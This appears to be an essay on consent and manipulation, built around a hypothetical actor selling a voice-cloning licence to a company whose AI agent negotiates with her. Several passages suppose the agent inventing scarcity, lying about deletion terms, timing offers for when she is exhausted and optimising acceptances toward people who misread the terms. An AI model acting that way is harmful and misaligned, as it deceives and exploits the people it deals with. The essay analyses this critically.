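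Prediction also allows a different deadline for each person. A studio booking gives every actor the same date, but a predictive system can identify the hour when each actor would find it hardest to wait. In another article, INSEAD Knowledge describes research suggesting that the best strategy is to hold an offer back for a while and then allow no time to deliberate, although people may find such offers insulting or manipulative. A human recruiter has to guess how long to hold back, while a system that knows when Mara's rent is due can time the offer more exactly.

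The party making an offer sometimes does better with a longer deadline. UVA Darden's *The Mathematics Behind Exploding Offers* reports that job seekers who already hold a safe offer become choosier about accepting others, which can make an extended offer worthwhile for the employer. This wouldn't help Mara, because she would take the rival's $2,000 however choosy she became, so the company would have no reason to give her more time.

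If she understands the licence and knows whether she wants to grant it, her consent is valid despite the deadline. But the company timed its offer so that she could not risk looking for a better price elsewhere, and then paid her much less than she might have got. This strengthens her complaint about the price.

### Can a cooling-off period put things right?

A cooling-off period lets a person withdraw without penalty for a set time after accepting. In the European Union, consumers can generally cancel an online or doorstep purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. An American federal rule allows three business days for many sales made at the buyer's home or at temporary premises such as a hotel room, but it doesn't cover purchases made entirely online. These rules protect people who buy things for private use, so they would not normally apply to Mara, who is selling a licence as part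 of her work. Even if the American rule did apply, the three business days might run out before the rival wrote.

Suppose the company gave her a week to cancel anyway. If it paid the $900 tonight, she could pay her rent, wait for the rival and return the money if the $2,000 came. The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming she always takes the option worth most to her.

| What the company offers | Average value to Mara | Average gain to the company |
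|---|---|---|
| $900 tonight, binding | $900 | $1,900 |
| $900, open for a week | $1,070 | $570 |
| $900 tonight, with a week to cancel | $1,670 | $570 |
| $900 after a week, with a right to cancel until then | $1,070 | $570 |

The right to cancel is worth $770 to her if the company pays at once. If it holds the money back until the week is over, she misses her rent, and the right is worth only $170. The company might also lower its price. Since accepting would no longer rule out a better deal, she might take any sum tonight that covered her rent. If the rival then failed to appear, she would be left with the lower price.

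The right to back out is useful only if people exercise it. In Niederle and Roth's experiment, applicants who could switch seldom gave up that option, and the market worked about as well as when all offers had to stay open. But these applicants could easily tell when a better offer had arrived, and switching cost them ten cents. People seem less likely to back out when no better offer arrives. Salvi and colleagues' book shoppers could swap their choice for a dollar, and most still kept it after learning that the chatbot had been promoting it. A cooling-off period would probably help Mara if the rival wrote to her, but less if she had to notice by herself that the licence gave too much away.

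Cancelling cannot undo everything. A relative who objected to deferred consent told van den Bos and colleagues, "What’s done is done. Then you can’t really go back". If the company clones Mara's voice tonight and releases an advert on the second day, people will have heard it by the time she cancels on the fourth. Its clients may have copies of the recordings, and the rival may have lost interest because someone else has already used her voice. European law leaves a similar gap for digital content, since a consumer who agrees to receive it immediately can lose the right to withdraw. The company could avoid most of these problems by paying Mara at once and waiting until the week is over to clone her voice.

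A person's silence during a cooling-off period also cannot make invalid consent valid. If the company lied about the deadline, or Mara never understood the licence, she may let the week pass without knowing she has a reason to cancel. Doctors who use deferred consent have to go back to the patient and ask for a yes. The company could correct whatever had gone wrong and do the same at the end of the week, but a yes from Mara would permit only later uses of her voice.

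## When does framing or tailored persuasion void consent?

A surgeon who recommends an operation can tell a patient that 90% of people survive it or that 10% die. Both figures describe the same risk, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival figure. This is framing, which means presenting the same facts or options in a way that changes what people choose. The agent that writes to Mara can also accurately describe its deal in two ways, as $900 by the morning or as a licence to copy her voice.

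Some people defend deliberate framing by arguing that some frame is unavoidable. The surgeon must give the risk as a survival rate or a death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. A cafeteria manager must put something at eye level. If the patient will hear some frame anyway, picking the one that leads to the better choice seems innocent.

The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He notices a rival for the job and bumps him out the door just as it closes. The fact that somebody was going to bump the rival anyway does not excuse Jones for pushing him out.

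The surgeon may still be innocent, because she probably wants what her patient wants, while Jones wants his rival to fail. But the story shows that we can't excuse a frame merely because some frame was unavoidable. We have to look at what the particular frame does to the person and why somebody chose it. Kiener's nurse got Betty to look at the evidence about her cancer but left her to weigh it herself, whereas a frame can affect how a person weighs the evidence.

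### What is manipulation?

People who object to the surgeon's framing usually call it manipulation. Roughly, manipulation is influence that works by tricking people, pressuring them or bypassing their reasoning, and that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, and each proposal fits some cases better than others.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The surgeon's frame fits this definition, since few patients would notice it. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the view but explains its appeal. Robbers and honest advisers both work in the open, so secrecy seems to distinguish manipulation from coercion and persuasion. Klenk objects that manipulation can also be open, as in a guilt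 trip. A mother who sighs that she will just spend Christmas alone is not hiding anything, and her son may give in while knowing exactly what she is doing.

On another view, manipulation is trickery, and lying is only one kind. A manipulator might also plant an unreasonable fear or draw someone's attention to something that hardly matters. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who tricks Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions about his wife. Nagging is harder to explain on this view, because a teenager who asks his parents for a new phone forty times has not misled them about anything.

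The teenager's case fits the view that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. But Iago can manipulate Othello by deceiving him, without any pressure. Most philosophers who defend the pressure view claim only that it covers some manipulation.

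If we combine the two views, manipulation is either trickery or pressure, but we still need to know what the two have in common. Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposed in 2025 that both work by getting people to make mistakes. Tricks give people mistaken beliefs or feelings, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement, as the teenager's parents do if they buy the phone while thinking they shouldn't. The doctor's patient is a harder case for Noggle, because the patient may sensibly decide that a good relationship with his doctor is worth taking a daily pill.

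On Massimo Renzo's account, also from 2025, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons. The victim either fails to do what they have reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. Renzo can therefore explain manipulation that is good for its victim. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a friend manipulates a woman into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. If he does this by making her feel guilty, she does the right thing for the wrong reason. But Renzo's account leaves out manipulation that nobody intends. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them into feeling guilty without consciously meaning to.

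Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition can cover every case of manipulation. In a 2025 book, he argues that an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a machine. The signs include exploiting someone's psychological weaknesses, concealing one's actions and behaving in ways people would not expect in the situation. Guilt trips and hidden frames are both manipulative to some degree on this account, and Cohen accepts that a host who calms a nervous guest with a joke is too. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that manipulation is not inherently wrong, because none of the features that might make it wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case.

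Klenk (2022) argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that manipulators are careless about other people's reasons. He compares them to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true. A manipulator chooses a method because it works, not because it shows the other person a reason to agree. This account covers open guilt trips as well as Iago, who planned carefully but did not care whether Othello had good reason to believe him. It also seems to cover a salesman who tells his customers only true and useful things about a car purely because that sells cars, even though most people would be glad to buy from him.

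According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert's *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) argues that when manipulation is wrong, its wrongness is "nothing over and above" the infringement of some other right. When Iago lies to Othello, we can point to a right not to be deceived. It is harder to say which right a guilt trip infringes, and Gibert would need to find one for every clear case of wrongful manipulation without inventing it for the purpose. Her approach still helps us think about consent, because we can ask what the company did to Mara without first agreeing on a definition of manipulation.

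### Which manipulation voids consent?

Many medical ethicists believe that manipulation invalidates consent. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, think that only deceptive manipulation does. They define manipulation as any non-coercive way of motivating people that disrespects their autonomy, and divide it into deceptive, motivational and circumstantial manipulation.

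In their example of deceptive manipulation, Bill tells Anne that his bike is in perfect shape. She pays him $100 for it, and the brakes fail on her first ride. Motivational manipulation gets someone to act on a desire that they would reject on reflection. A Hare Krishna member hands a passer-by a flower as a gift and then asks for a donation. The passer-by has no interest in supporting his group, but she feels bad about walking off with the flower, so she pays. Circumstantial manipulation changes someone's options by illegitimate means. Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and leaves his wallet at home on purpose, and John pays for them both because he doesn't want to make a fuss.

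Mandava and Millum judge whether each person's consent is valid by asking whether they received the relevant information, whether they understood it and whether someone else controlled their decision. They take their standard of control from coercion, where a threat voids consent if it leaves the person no reasonable alternative, but a threat to splash their shoes with water does not. Anne's consent is invalid because she thought she was buying a working bike. The woman with the flower and John both gave valid consent, though someone wronged them in getting it. She knew where her money was going and could have walked away. He knew what he was paying for and could have covered his own half.

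The same test applies to Khan, a doctor who is struggling to recruit patients for a trial of a blood pressure drug. A colleague advises him to use the "white coat effect": have a nurse show patients into his office and make them wait, then sit behind his desk in his coat and stethoscope, because these patients don't like to say no to doctors. Mandava and Millum call this motivational manipulation. They think the patients' consent could be valid but the strategy would be unethical, because they accept manipulation only if it leads to a sufficiently good result that no less objectionable method could achieve, and Khan's trial doesn't meet that standard. A company that wants a cheap licence would find it even harder to meet.

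Wearing a white coat may not, by itself, persuade many more patients to agree. In *Effect of different recruiter attire on trial participation in Lesotho*, Yoon, Stoffel and colleagues (2026) had two recruiters at a hospital clinic wear a white coat on randomly chosen days and casual clothes on others. Of the 682 patients they approached, 71% agreed to take part when the recruiter wore the coat and 68% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Who asked made more difference. A woman in her early thirties persuaded 77% of patients, and an older man 63%. But the patients were agreeing to a survey of 15 to 30 minutes, and the recruiters were not doctors, so Khan's patients might react differently.

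Under Mandava and Millum's test, the surgeon's framing usually leaves consent valid. A patient who hears that 90% survive can work out that 10% die, and she can refuse the operation. If she can't work it out, she doesn't understand the risk, and the surgeon should give her both figures.

Tailoring a message to its reader doesn't make it manipulative either. Mandava and Millum discuss a research centre in Ghana that local people trust because its projects have improved their health. A researcher there may emphasise his connection to the centre if his study is of the same kind, because their trust in the centre is then a good guide to his study. Doing so would be manipulative if his study were likely to benefit only his career. Similarly, the agent could tell Mara that an actor she admires has sold a licence, provided his situation was similar enough to hers for his choice to be a useful guide.

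Some medical ethicists are stricter. Merz (2023), in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, criticises a proposal to let researchers recruit people with well-known psychological techniques, such as framing benefits and losses or appealing to social norms. The proposal covers only people who are not especially vulnerable and would require researchers to tell ethics committees about their methods, but Merz still considers it an affront to voluntariness that lowers research to the "ethics" of the marketplace. Mara's licence falls between medical research and an ordinary sale, so the company should arguably be held to a higher standard than a furniture shop.

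But Mandava and Millum's test has a gap. Suppose subliminal advertising worked as well as people once feared, and a message flashed for a few milliseconds could make Mara press "accept". She might have read and understood the licence, and refusing would have been a reasonable alternative, yet her consent would clearly not be valid. The test should therefore also require that she was able to refuse. This addition makes little difference for now, because popular accounts of subliminal advertising wildly exaggerate its power, according to the encyclopedia, and even the most persuasive AI systems shift people's views and donations only modestly on average.

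Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation takes away autonomy. She argues that a manipulator usually relies on the other person to make a choice, and so doesn't deprive them of that choice. She also thinks autonomous people would not want to rule manipulation out, since it plays a part in ordinary life, especially in courtship. If she is right, loss of autonomy can't be the reason manipulation voids consent.

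But Buss's argument also applies to deception. The patient whose surgeon lied about the risks made her own choice too, but her consent was invalid because she didn't know what she was permitting. Buss's doubt therefore gives some reason to think that the woman with the flower consented to the donation, but no reason to think that Anne consented to buying a broken bike.

### Can a system manipulate people by accident?

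Suppose the company's system writes 20 versions of its message, sends each to 100 actors and keeps the version that gets the most acceptances. The winning version says, falsely, that only two licences are left, the sort of line that appears in many sales messages. Nobody at the company asked for a lie, and the system never checked whether the line was true.

Whether this is manipulation depends on how much intention manipulation requires. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating you and adds that they didn't realise they were doing it. Baron finds the apology strange because it suggests that people can manipulate each other unintentionally. But she doesn't think a manipulator needs a plan to deceive anyone. In her view, it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want and to be reckless about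 how you do it, even if you are unaware of this. The company wants acceptances and has not checked how its system gets them, so it could be a manipulator by that standard.

A system can also be so complicated that it is hard to find the person responsible. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk summarise an argument by the philosophers Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt that when platforms manipulate people by maximising engagement, the manipulation emerges from the system as a whole and we cannot trace it to any individual's intentions. Others say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that we should blame designers who don't take enough care to prevent manipulation. The last suggestion is the most useful here, because the company could easily have compared the winning message with the facts.

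From the victim's point of view, the manipulator's intention may not matter much. Klenk imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg, and argues that Othello's beliefs would still be flawed in the same way. In his view, a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, and technology can be part of that explanation even if it has no intentions.

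Consent can also be invalid when nobody meant to mislead. Mandava and Millum borrow a definition of deception that requires intentionally causing a false belief. Nobody meant to mislead Mara, so the line about two licences might not count as deception. But it misleads her about what she loses by waiting, just as a false deadline would, and the party that wants her consent caused her mistake. The company also has good reason to think the line affects people's decisions, since that is why its system kept it. If Mara accepts because of the line, her consent is invalid.

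### What if the company doesn't know?

The company might never have seen the message, and might have forbidden it if asked. It could then say it is as innocent as someone who buys a bike without knowing that somebody forced the owner to sell.

Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, discusses cases of this kind, in which a third party uses threats to get one person to consent to what another person wants to do. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer had argued that such consent can be valid. In their example, a pimp threatens to beat a woman unless she earns $500 that evening, and she offers a client sex for $100. They say the client is not guilty of rape, even if he knows about the threat. Millum disagrees, arguing that if the client can spare $100 for sex, he can give it to her without the sex, and that by going ahead he takes advantage of the threat.

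In Millum's clearest case, someone threatens to beat a woman up unless she gives another man $500. She pays him. He knows nothing about the threat and puts the money in his mattress. Once she is safe, she asks for it back. He ought to return it, which suggests that her consent to the transfer was invalid from the start. Consent is valid only if the person with authority over the decision makes it herself, and here the coercer made it for her.

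The man did nothing wrong by accepting the money, because he had no reason to suspect a threat. Someone who does know about the threat has to consider what he and the victim would reasonably decide together. In another of Millum's cases, a woman must sell her bike for $100 or take a beating. The buyer needs a bike to get to work and can't afford to give her the money for nothing. Millum thinks it is permissible for him to buy the bike, even though her consent is invalid, because a sale is the best option that is fair to them both.

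Millum writes about threats, but much of his reasoning also applies to deception. Suppose the agent told Mara that the company would delete the clone after a year, but the licence has no time limit. She agreed to a one-year licence at most, so the company does not have her permission to use the clone for longer. If the company doesn't know that the agent misled her, it may not deserve blame for using her voice, but she still hasn't consented to the longer use. Once the company finds out, it has to stop or ask her again.

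Asking again would help Mara more than the woman with the bike. If the buyer tells the woman he knows about the threat, she still faces a beating. If the company tells Mara the truth about the licence, she no longer holds the false belief and can decide whether she wants the deal on its real terms. The company has little excuse for going ahead without asking her again.

If the agent had only made Mara feel guilty, her consent would probably stand. Millum describes a 16-year-old who joins a medical study because his mother will be mad if he doesn't, and thinks such pressure is probably too weak to void consent. The company would still owe Mara an apology for its agent's behavior.

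The company is also much less of an outsider than the man with the mattress. It chose the agent, told it to get acceptances, and profits from each one. Millum says that people who have reason to suspect coercion must try to find out more, although this can be difficult. For example, researchers in Nigeria who wonder whether a woman's husband has threatened her may put her in danger by asking. But the company can read its agent's messages, and if it chooses not to, it can't use ignorance of their contents as an excuse.

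### Three messages to Mara

Suppose first that the agent writes to Mara at eight in the evening and tells her that if she accepts tonight, the $900 will be in her account by nine the next morning. This is true, and she has good reason to care about it because her rent is due.

In a second version, the agent sends the same sentence at 11:20, after she has spent the day recording. The system has predicted that she will be too tired by then to question the terms.

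In a third version, the agent tells Mara at eight o'clock that the company's producers listened to hundreds of actors and kept coming back to her voice. The system picked this line because she lost a part last week and it predicts that praise will persuade her.

The table shows whether each message would be manipulative on the accounts we have considered, assuming for now that the praise is true.

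| Account | True, relevant fact | Same fact when she is tired | Praise that works on her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes, if she can't easily tell why she received it |
| Trickery | No | Probably not | Yes, if it distracts her from the terms |
| Pressure | No | No | No |
| Noggle | No | Yes, if she accepts against her better judgement | Yes, if it leads her into a mistake |
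| Renzo | No | Only if someone intended her to reason badly | Only if someone intended her to reason badly |
| Cohen | Hardly | More so | More so |
| Klenk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Klenk's account gives the most surprising result, because it counts the system as careless about Mara's reasons even when it told her a true and relevant fact. The system chose that fact only because it expected her to accept. But the message still gave her a good reason. If she understands the licence and accepts because she wants the money by nine, her consent is valid. Whether the company should also have told her other things is a separate question.

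The late message is harder to judge. Mandava and Millum describe someone who wants a colleague, Sebastian, to give to charity and waits to ask him until he is in the break room, where others can hear. They don't think this is manipulative as long as Sebastian was going there anyway, but it would be if the person had lured him there with a false promise of cake. Mara was going to be tired anyway, so by the same reasoning the company doesn't seem to have manipulated her.

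Sebastian cares about his reputation for generosity and would still think it worth considering the next day, but Mara would not regard being tired as a reason to sell her voice. If she accepts mainly because she wants to stop thinking about the offer and go to bed, she acts on a desire that she would reject on reflection, which makes this motivational manipulation. Her consent is then valid but wrongfully obtained. If she is too tired to follow the terms, her consent is invalid because she doesn't understand them. If the agent kept her up by falsely promising a call from a producer, it changed her circumstances by deception, which is worse than merely noticing that she was tired.

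True praise does not make Mara's consent invalid either, because she still knows what she is selling and for how much. But the praise is a poor reason to accept $900, since a voice that the producers kept coming back to is probably worth more. Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for how manipulative an influence is. In that spirit, suppose the agent had added that it mentioned the producers because she had just lost a part. She would probably have felt less flattered and looked at the price again. If the praise worked only because she didn't know this, the company took advantage of her disappointment, and she has a fair complaint.

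False praise is more serious. Mara may accept partly because she thinks that producers who admire her voice will find good work for the clone. If they have never listened to her, she is wrong about something that matters to her decision. The company can't dismiss the praise as ordinary business flattery that nobody takes seriously, because its own system has estimated how much difference it makes. Suppose the system predicts that, out of every 100 actors like her, 80 will accept if they read the praise and 72 if they don't. If the praise puts nobody off, 8 of the 80 acceptances, or one in ten, depend on a lie. The company can't tell whether Mara's is one of them, so it should tell her the truth and ask again before it clones her voice.

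## Does being predicted make a choice less free?

Suppose the company tells Mara no lies, writes to her at a reasonable hour and pays a fair price. Its system has still worked out in advance that she will say yes. Some people find this disturbing in itself, as if the system had settled the matter before she read the message. We can put their worry as a short argument:

1. The company knew that Mara would accept.
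2. If the company knew that she would accept, she could not refuse.
3. Consent is valid only if the person could have refused.
4. Therefore, Mara's consent is invalid.

The company did not strictly know that Mara would accept, since its system put the chance at 80%. But the argument fails even if the forecast was certain. If the company knows that Mara will accept, then she will, because nobody can know something false. It doesn't follow that she must. A friend who watches her press "accept" also knows that she is accepting, and that knowledge doesn't make her accept. A forecast comes earlier, but it still depends on what she is going to do. If she were going to refuse, an accurate system would forecast a refusal.

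People predict each other all the time without making consent invalid. A traveller who needs a car probably asks the friend who seems most likely to lend one. Good reasons also tend to make people more predictable. If the company offered $2,500 for the same licence, its system could predict with near certainty that Mara would accept, but nobody would think she was less free than she is at $900.

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, suspects that we hesitate to call most advertising manipulative partly because it doesn't rely on special knowledge of the person. A system that models Mara has such knowledge, but so does a close friend choosing her birthday present. Special knowledge therefore can't be enough to make an influence wrong.

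Even if a forecast could be certain only if determinism were true, the forecast would not be what made a choice less free. Determinism means that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it rules out free choice, it does so whether or not anybody makes a forecast, and every patient's consent to surgery is as doubtful as Mara's. Philosophers still disagree about whether it does. *No Easy Compatibilism* argues that three recent attempts to show that it does not all deny, without saying so, either that the past is fixed or that the laws are. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that even determinism would not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours.

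### A threat that nobody makes

A subliminal message that made Mara press "accept" would void her consent. The premise that consent requires an ability to refuse looks safer because it seems to explain why, but *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) gives a reason to doubt that explanation.

Harry Frankfurt argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. He imagines Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. If Jones panics, forgets his reasons and obeys, we excuse him. If he would have given in to the threat but acts on his earlier decision, we don't excuse him, because the threat did not lead him to act.

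One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the punishment, so Frankfurt introduces Black, who wants Jones to act in a certain way and can tell what he is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before he picks one of the options. If Jones is about to decide otherwise, Black will intervene with a threat, a potion or direct control of Jones's brain. Jones, for his own reasons, decides as Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible although he had no alternative. He adds that a machine could take Black's place.

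Suppose the company's system has orders to threaten Mara with false rumours if it predicts she will refuse. It predicts she will accept, so it sends the ordinary offer, and she takes it because she wants the money. The orders are outrageous, but they played no part in her decision, and her consent seems as valid as it would have been without them. Similarly, a surgeon who would have operated whatever the patient said still has consent if the patient willingly said yes. Kiener and Patterson might object that such a company never treated the decision as Mara's and so has lost the standing to rely on it. But the company got Mara's answer by asking her, unlike the police officer in their comparison, who gets the confession by torture.

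If this is right, the reason Mara accepted matters more than whether she had an alternative. The subliminal message would invalidate her consent because it would make her accept regardless of what she thinks of the deal.

*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* holds that anyone persuaded by Frankfurt's story has been "taken in by a bad argument". One weak point is that Black's forecast of what Jones will decide does not show that Jones can't start to decide otherwise. In *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, Alvarez objects that the story needs a device that could make someone perform an action he cannot avoid, which she thinks is inconsistent with what it is to act. These critics may be right that responsibility, and perhaps consent, requires an alternative, but they argue for it by doubting that Black could take away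 Jones's alternatives. If Black can't take them away with potions and brain control, a company that only makes forecasts can hardly take away Mara's.

### When the system searches for a yes

A stronger argument starts from how the system uses its forecasts. It tests many offers on its model of Mara and sends the one that does best. Suppose, to simplify, that it has 100 possible offers and that each would suit a random 5% of actors. If it sent everyone the same offer, 5% would accept. If it could forecast every answer and choose each actor's offer accordingly, 99.4% would accept, because only 0.6% would dislike all 100. Nearly all the refusals would then occur in the simulation, at no loss to the company. Mara can still turn down the offer she receives, but if she had been inclined to do so, the system would have sent her a different one.

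This gives the company a kind of control that a friend who merely guesses well doesn't have. The system in Mara's original case provides less of it, because it predicts a one-in-five chance that she will refuse and selects offers for profit rather than for the highest chance of acceptance. Better forecasts would increase this control.

Black's plan has no effect as long as Jones cooperates, whereas the search determines which offer Mara receives. Frankfurt's point still applies to the 99 offers she never sees, because they don't influence her reasons for accepting or refusing the one she does see. The search explains why the company had an offer Mara would accept, but not why it appealed to her. In the same way, if a casting director auditions a hundred actors and hires one with a Scottish accent, the auditions explain why the recording has a Scottish accent, but not why the actor has one.

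Defenders of the selection argument could answer with a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, which Torek discusses in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*. In a deterministic universe, a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which fertilised egg will grow into a man who brings the event about, and she creates it. The man, Ernie, is sane and self-controlled. In Torek's version, he deliberates carefully and then steals a wallet. The story is meant to make us doubt that Ernie acts freely, and then that anyone in a deterministic world does.

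Torek describes how Deery and Nahmias distinguish Ernie from an ordinary thief. An ordinary thief might forget about the wallet if his sister called with exciting news, but Diana would have foreseen the call and made sure Ernie's phone was off. Torek adds that if Ernie had reasoned differently, Diana could have used other motives to get the same result, and that her control therefore "usurps" his. A system with enough offers resembles Diana in both respects. If a friend would talk Mara out of the deal at nine, the system can write at eleven, when the friend is asleep. If money did not tempt her, the system could try praise.

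Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument uses a series of cases about a man called Plum. In one, neuroscientists control Plum's thinking directly, and in another, they only design him at the start of his life. Later cases replace the neuroscientists with a strict upbringing and then with ordinary determinism. Pereboom finds that no difference between the cases would make Plum responsible in some but not in others, so he concludes that nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he considers Fischer's reply that Plum is responsible if the scientists only designed him. Fischer holds that Plum is not responsible if they intervene directly, because the process that produces his action is not his own.

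Todd says that people who think free will is compatible with determinism can take a hard line and accept that someone like Ernie is free, or a soft line and look for a difference between him and the rest of us. Mara can count as free on either line. Diana made Ernie, and the neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain, but Mara already had her needs and tastes, and the company changed only the offer and its timing. If Pereboom's argument works, it applies to everyone, whether or not anyone predicts their choices. It is also about what people deserve, and Mara can give permission without deserving praise or blame for it.

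The similarity between the system and Diana is still worrying. Deery and Nahmias hold that a person is fully free only if no other cause controls the action more firmly than her own agency does, and a very good system might control Mara's acceptance more firmly than she does. According to Torek, the philosophers Tierney and Glick object that this view turns responsibility into a competition, although people who work together towards a goal can all be responsible for the result. Control over a sale need not be a competition either. A shoe seller who brings out pair after pair until one fits makes sure that customers with very different feet all buy, but the customers still control what they buy.

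### Does it matter what the search finds?

The seller's persistence is harmless because the shoes have to fit. A system that searches for an offer someone will accept may not have to find one that suits them. Suppose the licence lets the company use Mara's clone in gambling adverts, which she would hate. A system that can change the terms forecasts that she would refuse, so it removes gambling adverts from the licence and she accepts. Another system can change only the hour and the wording. It forecasts that she would refuse at noon but would skim the clause at 11:20 at night, so it sends the offer at 11:20 and she accepts a licence that still allows gambling adverts.

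We can therefore ask what would have happened if Mara had had a good reason to refuse. If the company would have had to offer her something better, the search gives her some influence over the deal, even if she never hears about the search and the price is still unfair. She has no influence if the system would instead have found a moment when she had forgotten that reason.

The ordinary conditions of valid consent are enough to deal with a search that finds lapses. If Mara skims the clause and doesn't know that she is permitting gambling adverts, her consent to them is invalid, just as it would be if the message had reached her at 11:20 by chance. But the search can make such failures much more common. Suppose 10% of actors misread the licence at noon and 40% misread it at 11:20. Those who misread it accept 80% of the time, and those who understand it accept 20% of the time. At noon, 26%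 of actors accept, and about three in ten of them have misread the licence. At 11:20, 44% accept, and nearly three quarters of them have misread it. A system that maximizes acceptances will choose 11:20, although nobody told it to target confused people.

### What does an acceptance prove?

When someone accepts an offer, they give permission. They also give some evidence that the deal is good for them, because people tend to turn down bad deals. Companies rely on this evidence when they boast that most customers take their offers, and economists rely on it when they infer people's interests from their choices. But if an AI system selects offers by predicting who will accept them, acceptance may no longer be evidence that the deal is good, even if it still gives permission.

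Suppose half of all offers are good for the people who receive them. People accept 70% of the good offers and 20% of the bad ones. The table shows what happens if a system starts sending the bad offers only to people who are likely to accept them.

| Who receives the bad offers | Good offers accepted, out of 100 | Bad offers accepted, out of 100 | Share of accepted offers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
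| Anyone | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| People with a 70% chance of accepting them | 70 | 70 | 50% |
| People with a 90% chance of accepting them | 70 | 90 | 44% |

Without targeting, people accept good offers 3.5 times as often as bad ones, so acceptance is fairly good evidence that an offer is good. When targeting leads people to accept both equally often, acceptance is no evidence either way, and an accepted offer has the same 50% chance of being good as any other. When the targeting is better still, acceptance is slight evidence that an offer is bad.

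Everyone in the table may have given valid consent. The people who took bad offers could have fully understood them, and competent adults can agree to bad deals. But a company that uses forecasts to decide who gets which offer can't use its acceptance rate as proof that its offers are good. If its agent tells Mara that 80% of actors like her said yes, that shouldn't reassure her much. The company could get some evidence of its offers' quality by sending some of them to actors picked at random and counting only those actors' answers.

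### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, is a famous philosophical puzzle about whether a forecast should change how a person chooses. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor that is usually right has already examined you. If it expected you to take only the opaque box, it put the million inside. If it expected you to take both, it left that box empty.

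People who take only the opaque box usually find a million dollars in it, which seems a good reason to do the same. But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. These arguments conflict even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability p whatever you choose, people who take one box get p × $1,000,000 on average, and people who take both get $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Taking one box has the higher average once p exceeds 50.05%.

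Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that you should take both boxes if the predictor only uses statistical patterns, as a real one could today. An almost perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts. Neal argues that, on some views of consciousness, the simulated person would be conscious too, so you couldn't tell whether you were the real person or the simulation. You should then take one box, because your decision may determine what goes into that box.

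The puzzle would be pointless if a forecast took away the choice. Neal specifies that people are free, in the ordinary sense, to reconsider after the prediction and reach a different conclusion. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called the question "idle" if a person's character has already determined the answer, but his objection is to determinism and would apply even without a predictor.

Mara is in a similar position, except that she can see what is in the box. Suppose the system always forecasts correctly and offers $1,801 to any actor who would turn down $1,800. Stubborn actors then do much better than she does, but that doesn't give her a reason to refuse the $900, because the system has already chosen her offer and refusing is worth only $800 to her on average. Being stubborn would have helped her last week, when the system was building its model of her. Refusing now makes sense only if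 she expects to hear from the company again, because the system may then learn from her refusal and offer more.

### How do people react to a forecast?

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, turned Newcomb's problem into an experiment with real money. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told some participants that an AI's prediction of their choice had already determined what was in Box B, and told others that a random device had determined it. The four studies had 1,305 participants.

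In the first study, 41% of the people in the AI group gave up the sure dollar and took only Box B, compared with 26% in the random group. In the second, 45% of people who only heard that an AI had made a prediction gave up the dollar, as did 42% of those who first chatted with a chatbot about their attitudes to money and risk, compared with 15% in both random groups. Over the two studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. No AI had predicted anything, and in the first study the program put $3 in Box B for everyone, so people gained nothing by giving up the dollar.

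The third study used three imagined situations. In one, a phone company has already decided who will get a cheaper plan, based on a forecast of which customers use little data. A customer must then decide whether to claim a free data coupon. Across all three, people gave up the extra benefit, such as the coupon, 11% of the time when there was no forecast, 27% when an AI had made one and 37% when a human expert had. People were therefore at least as willing to defer to a human forecaster as to an AI.

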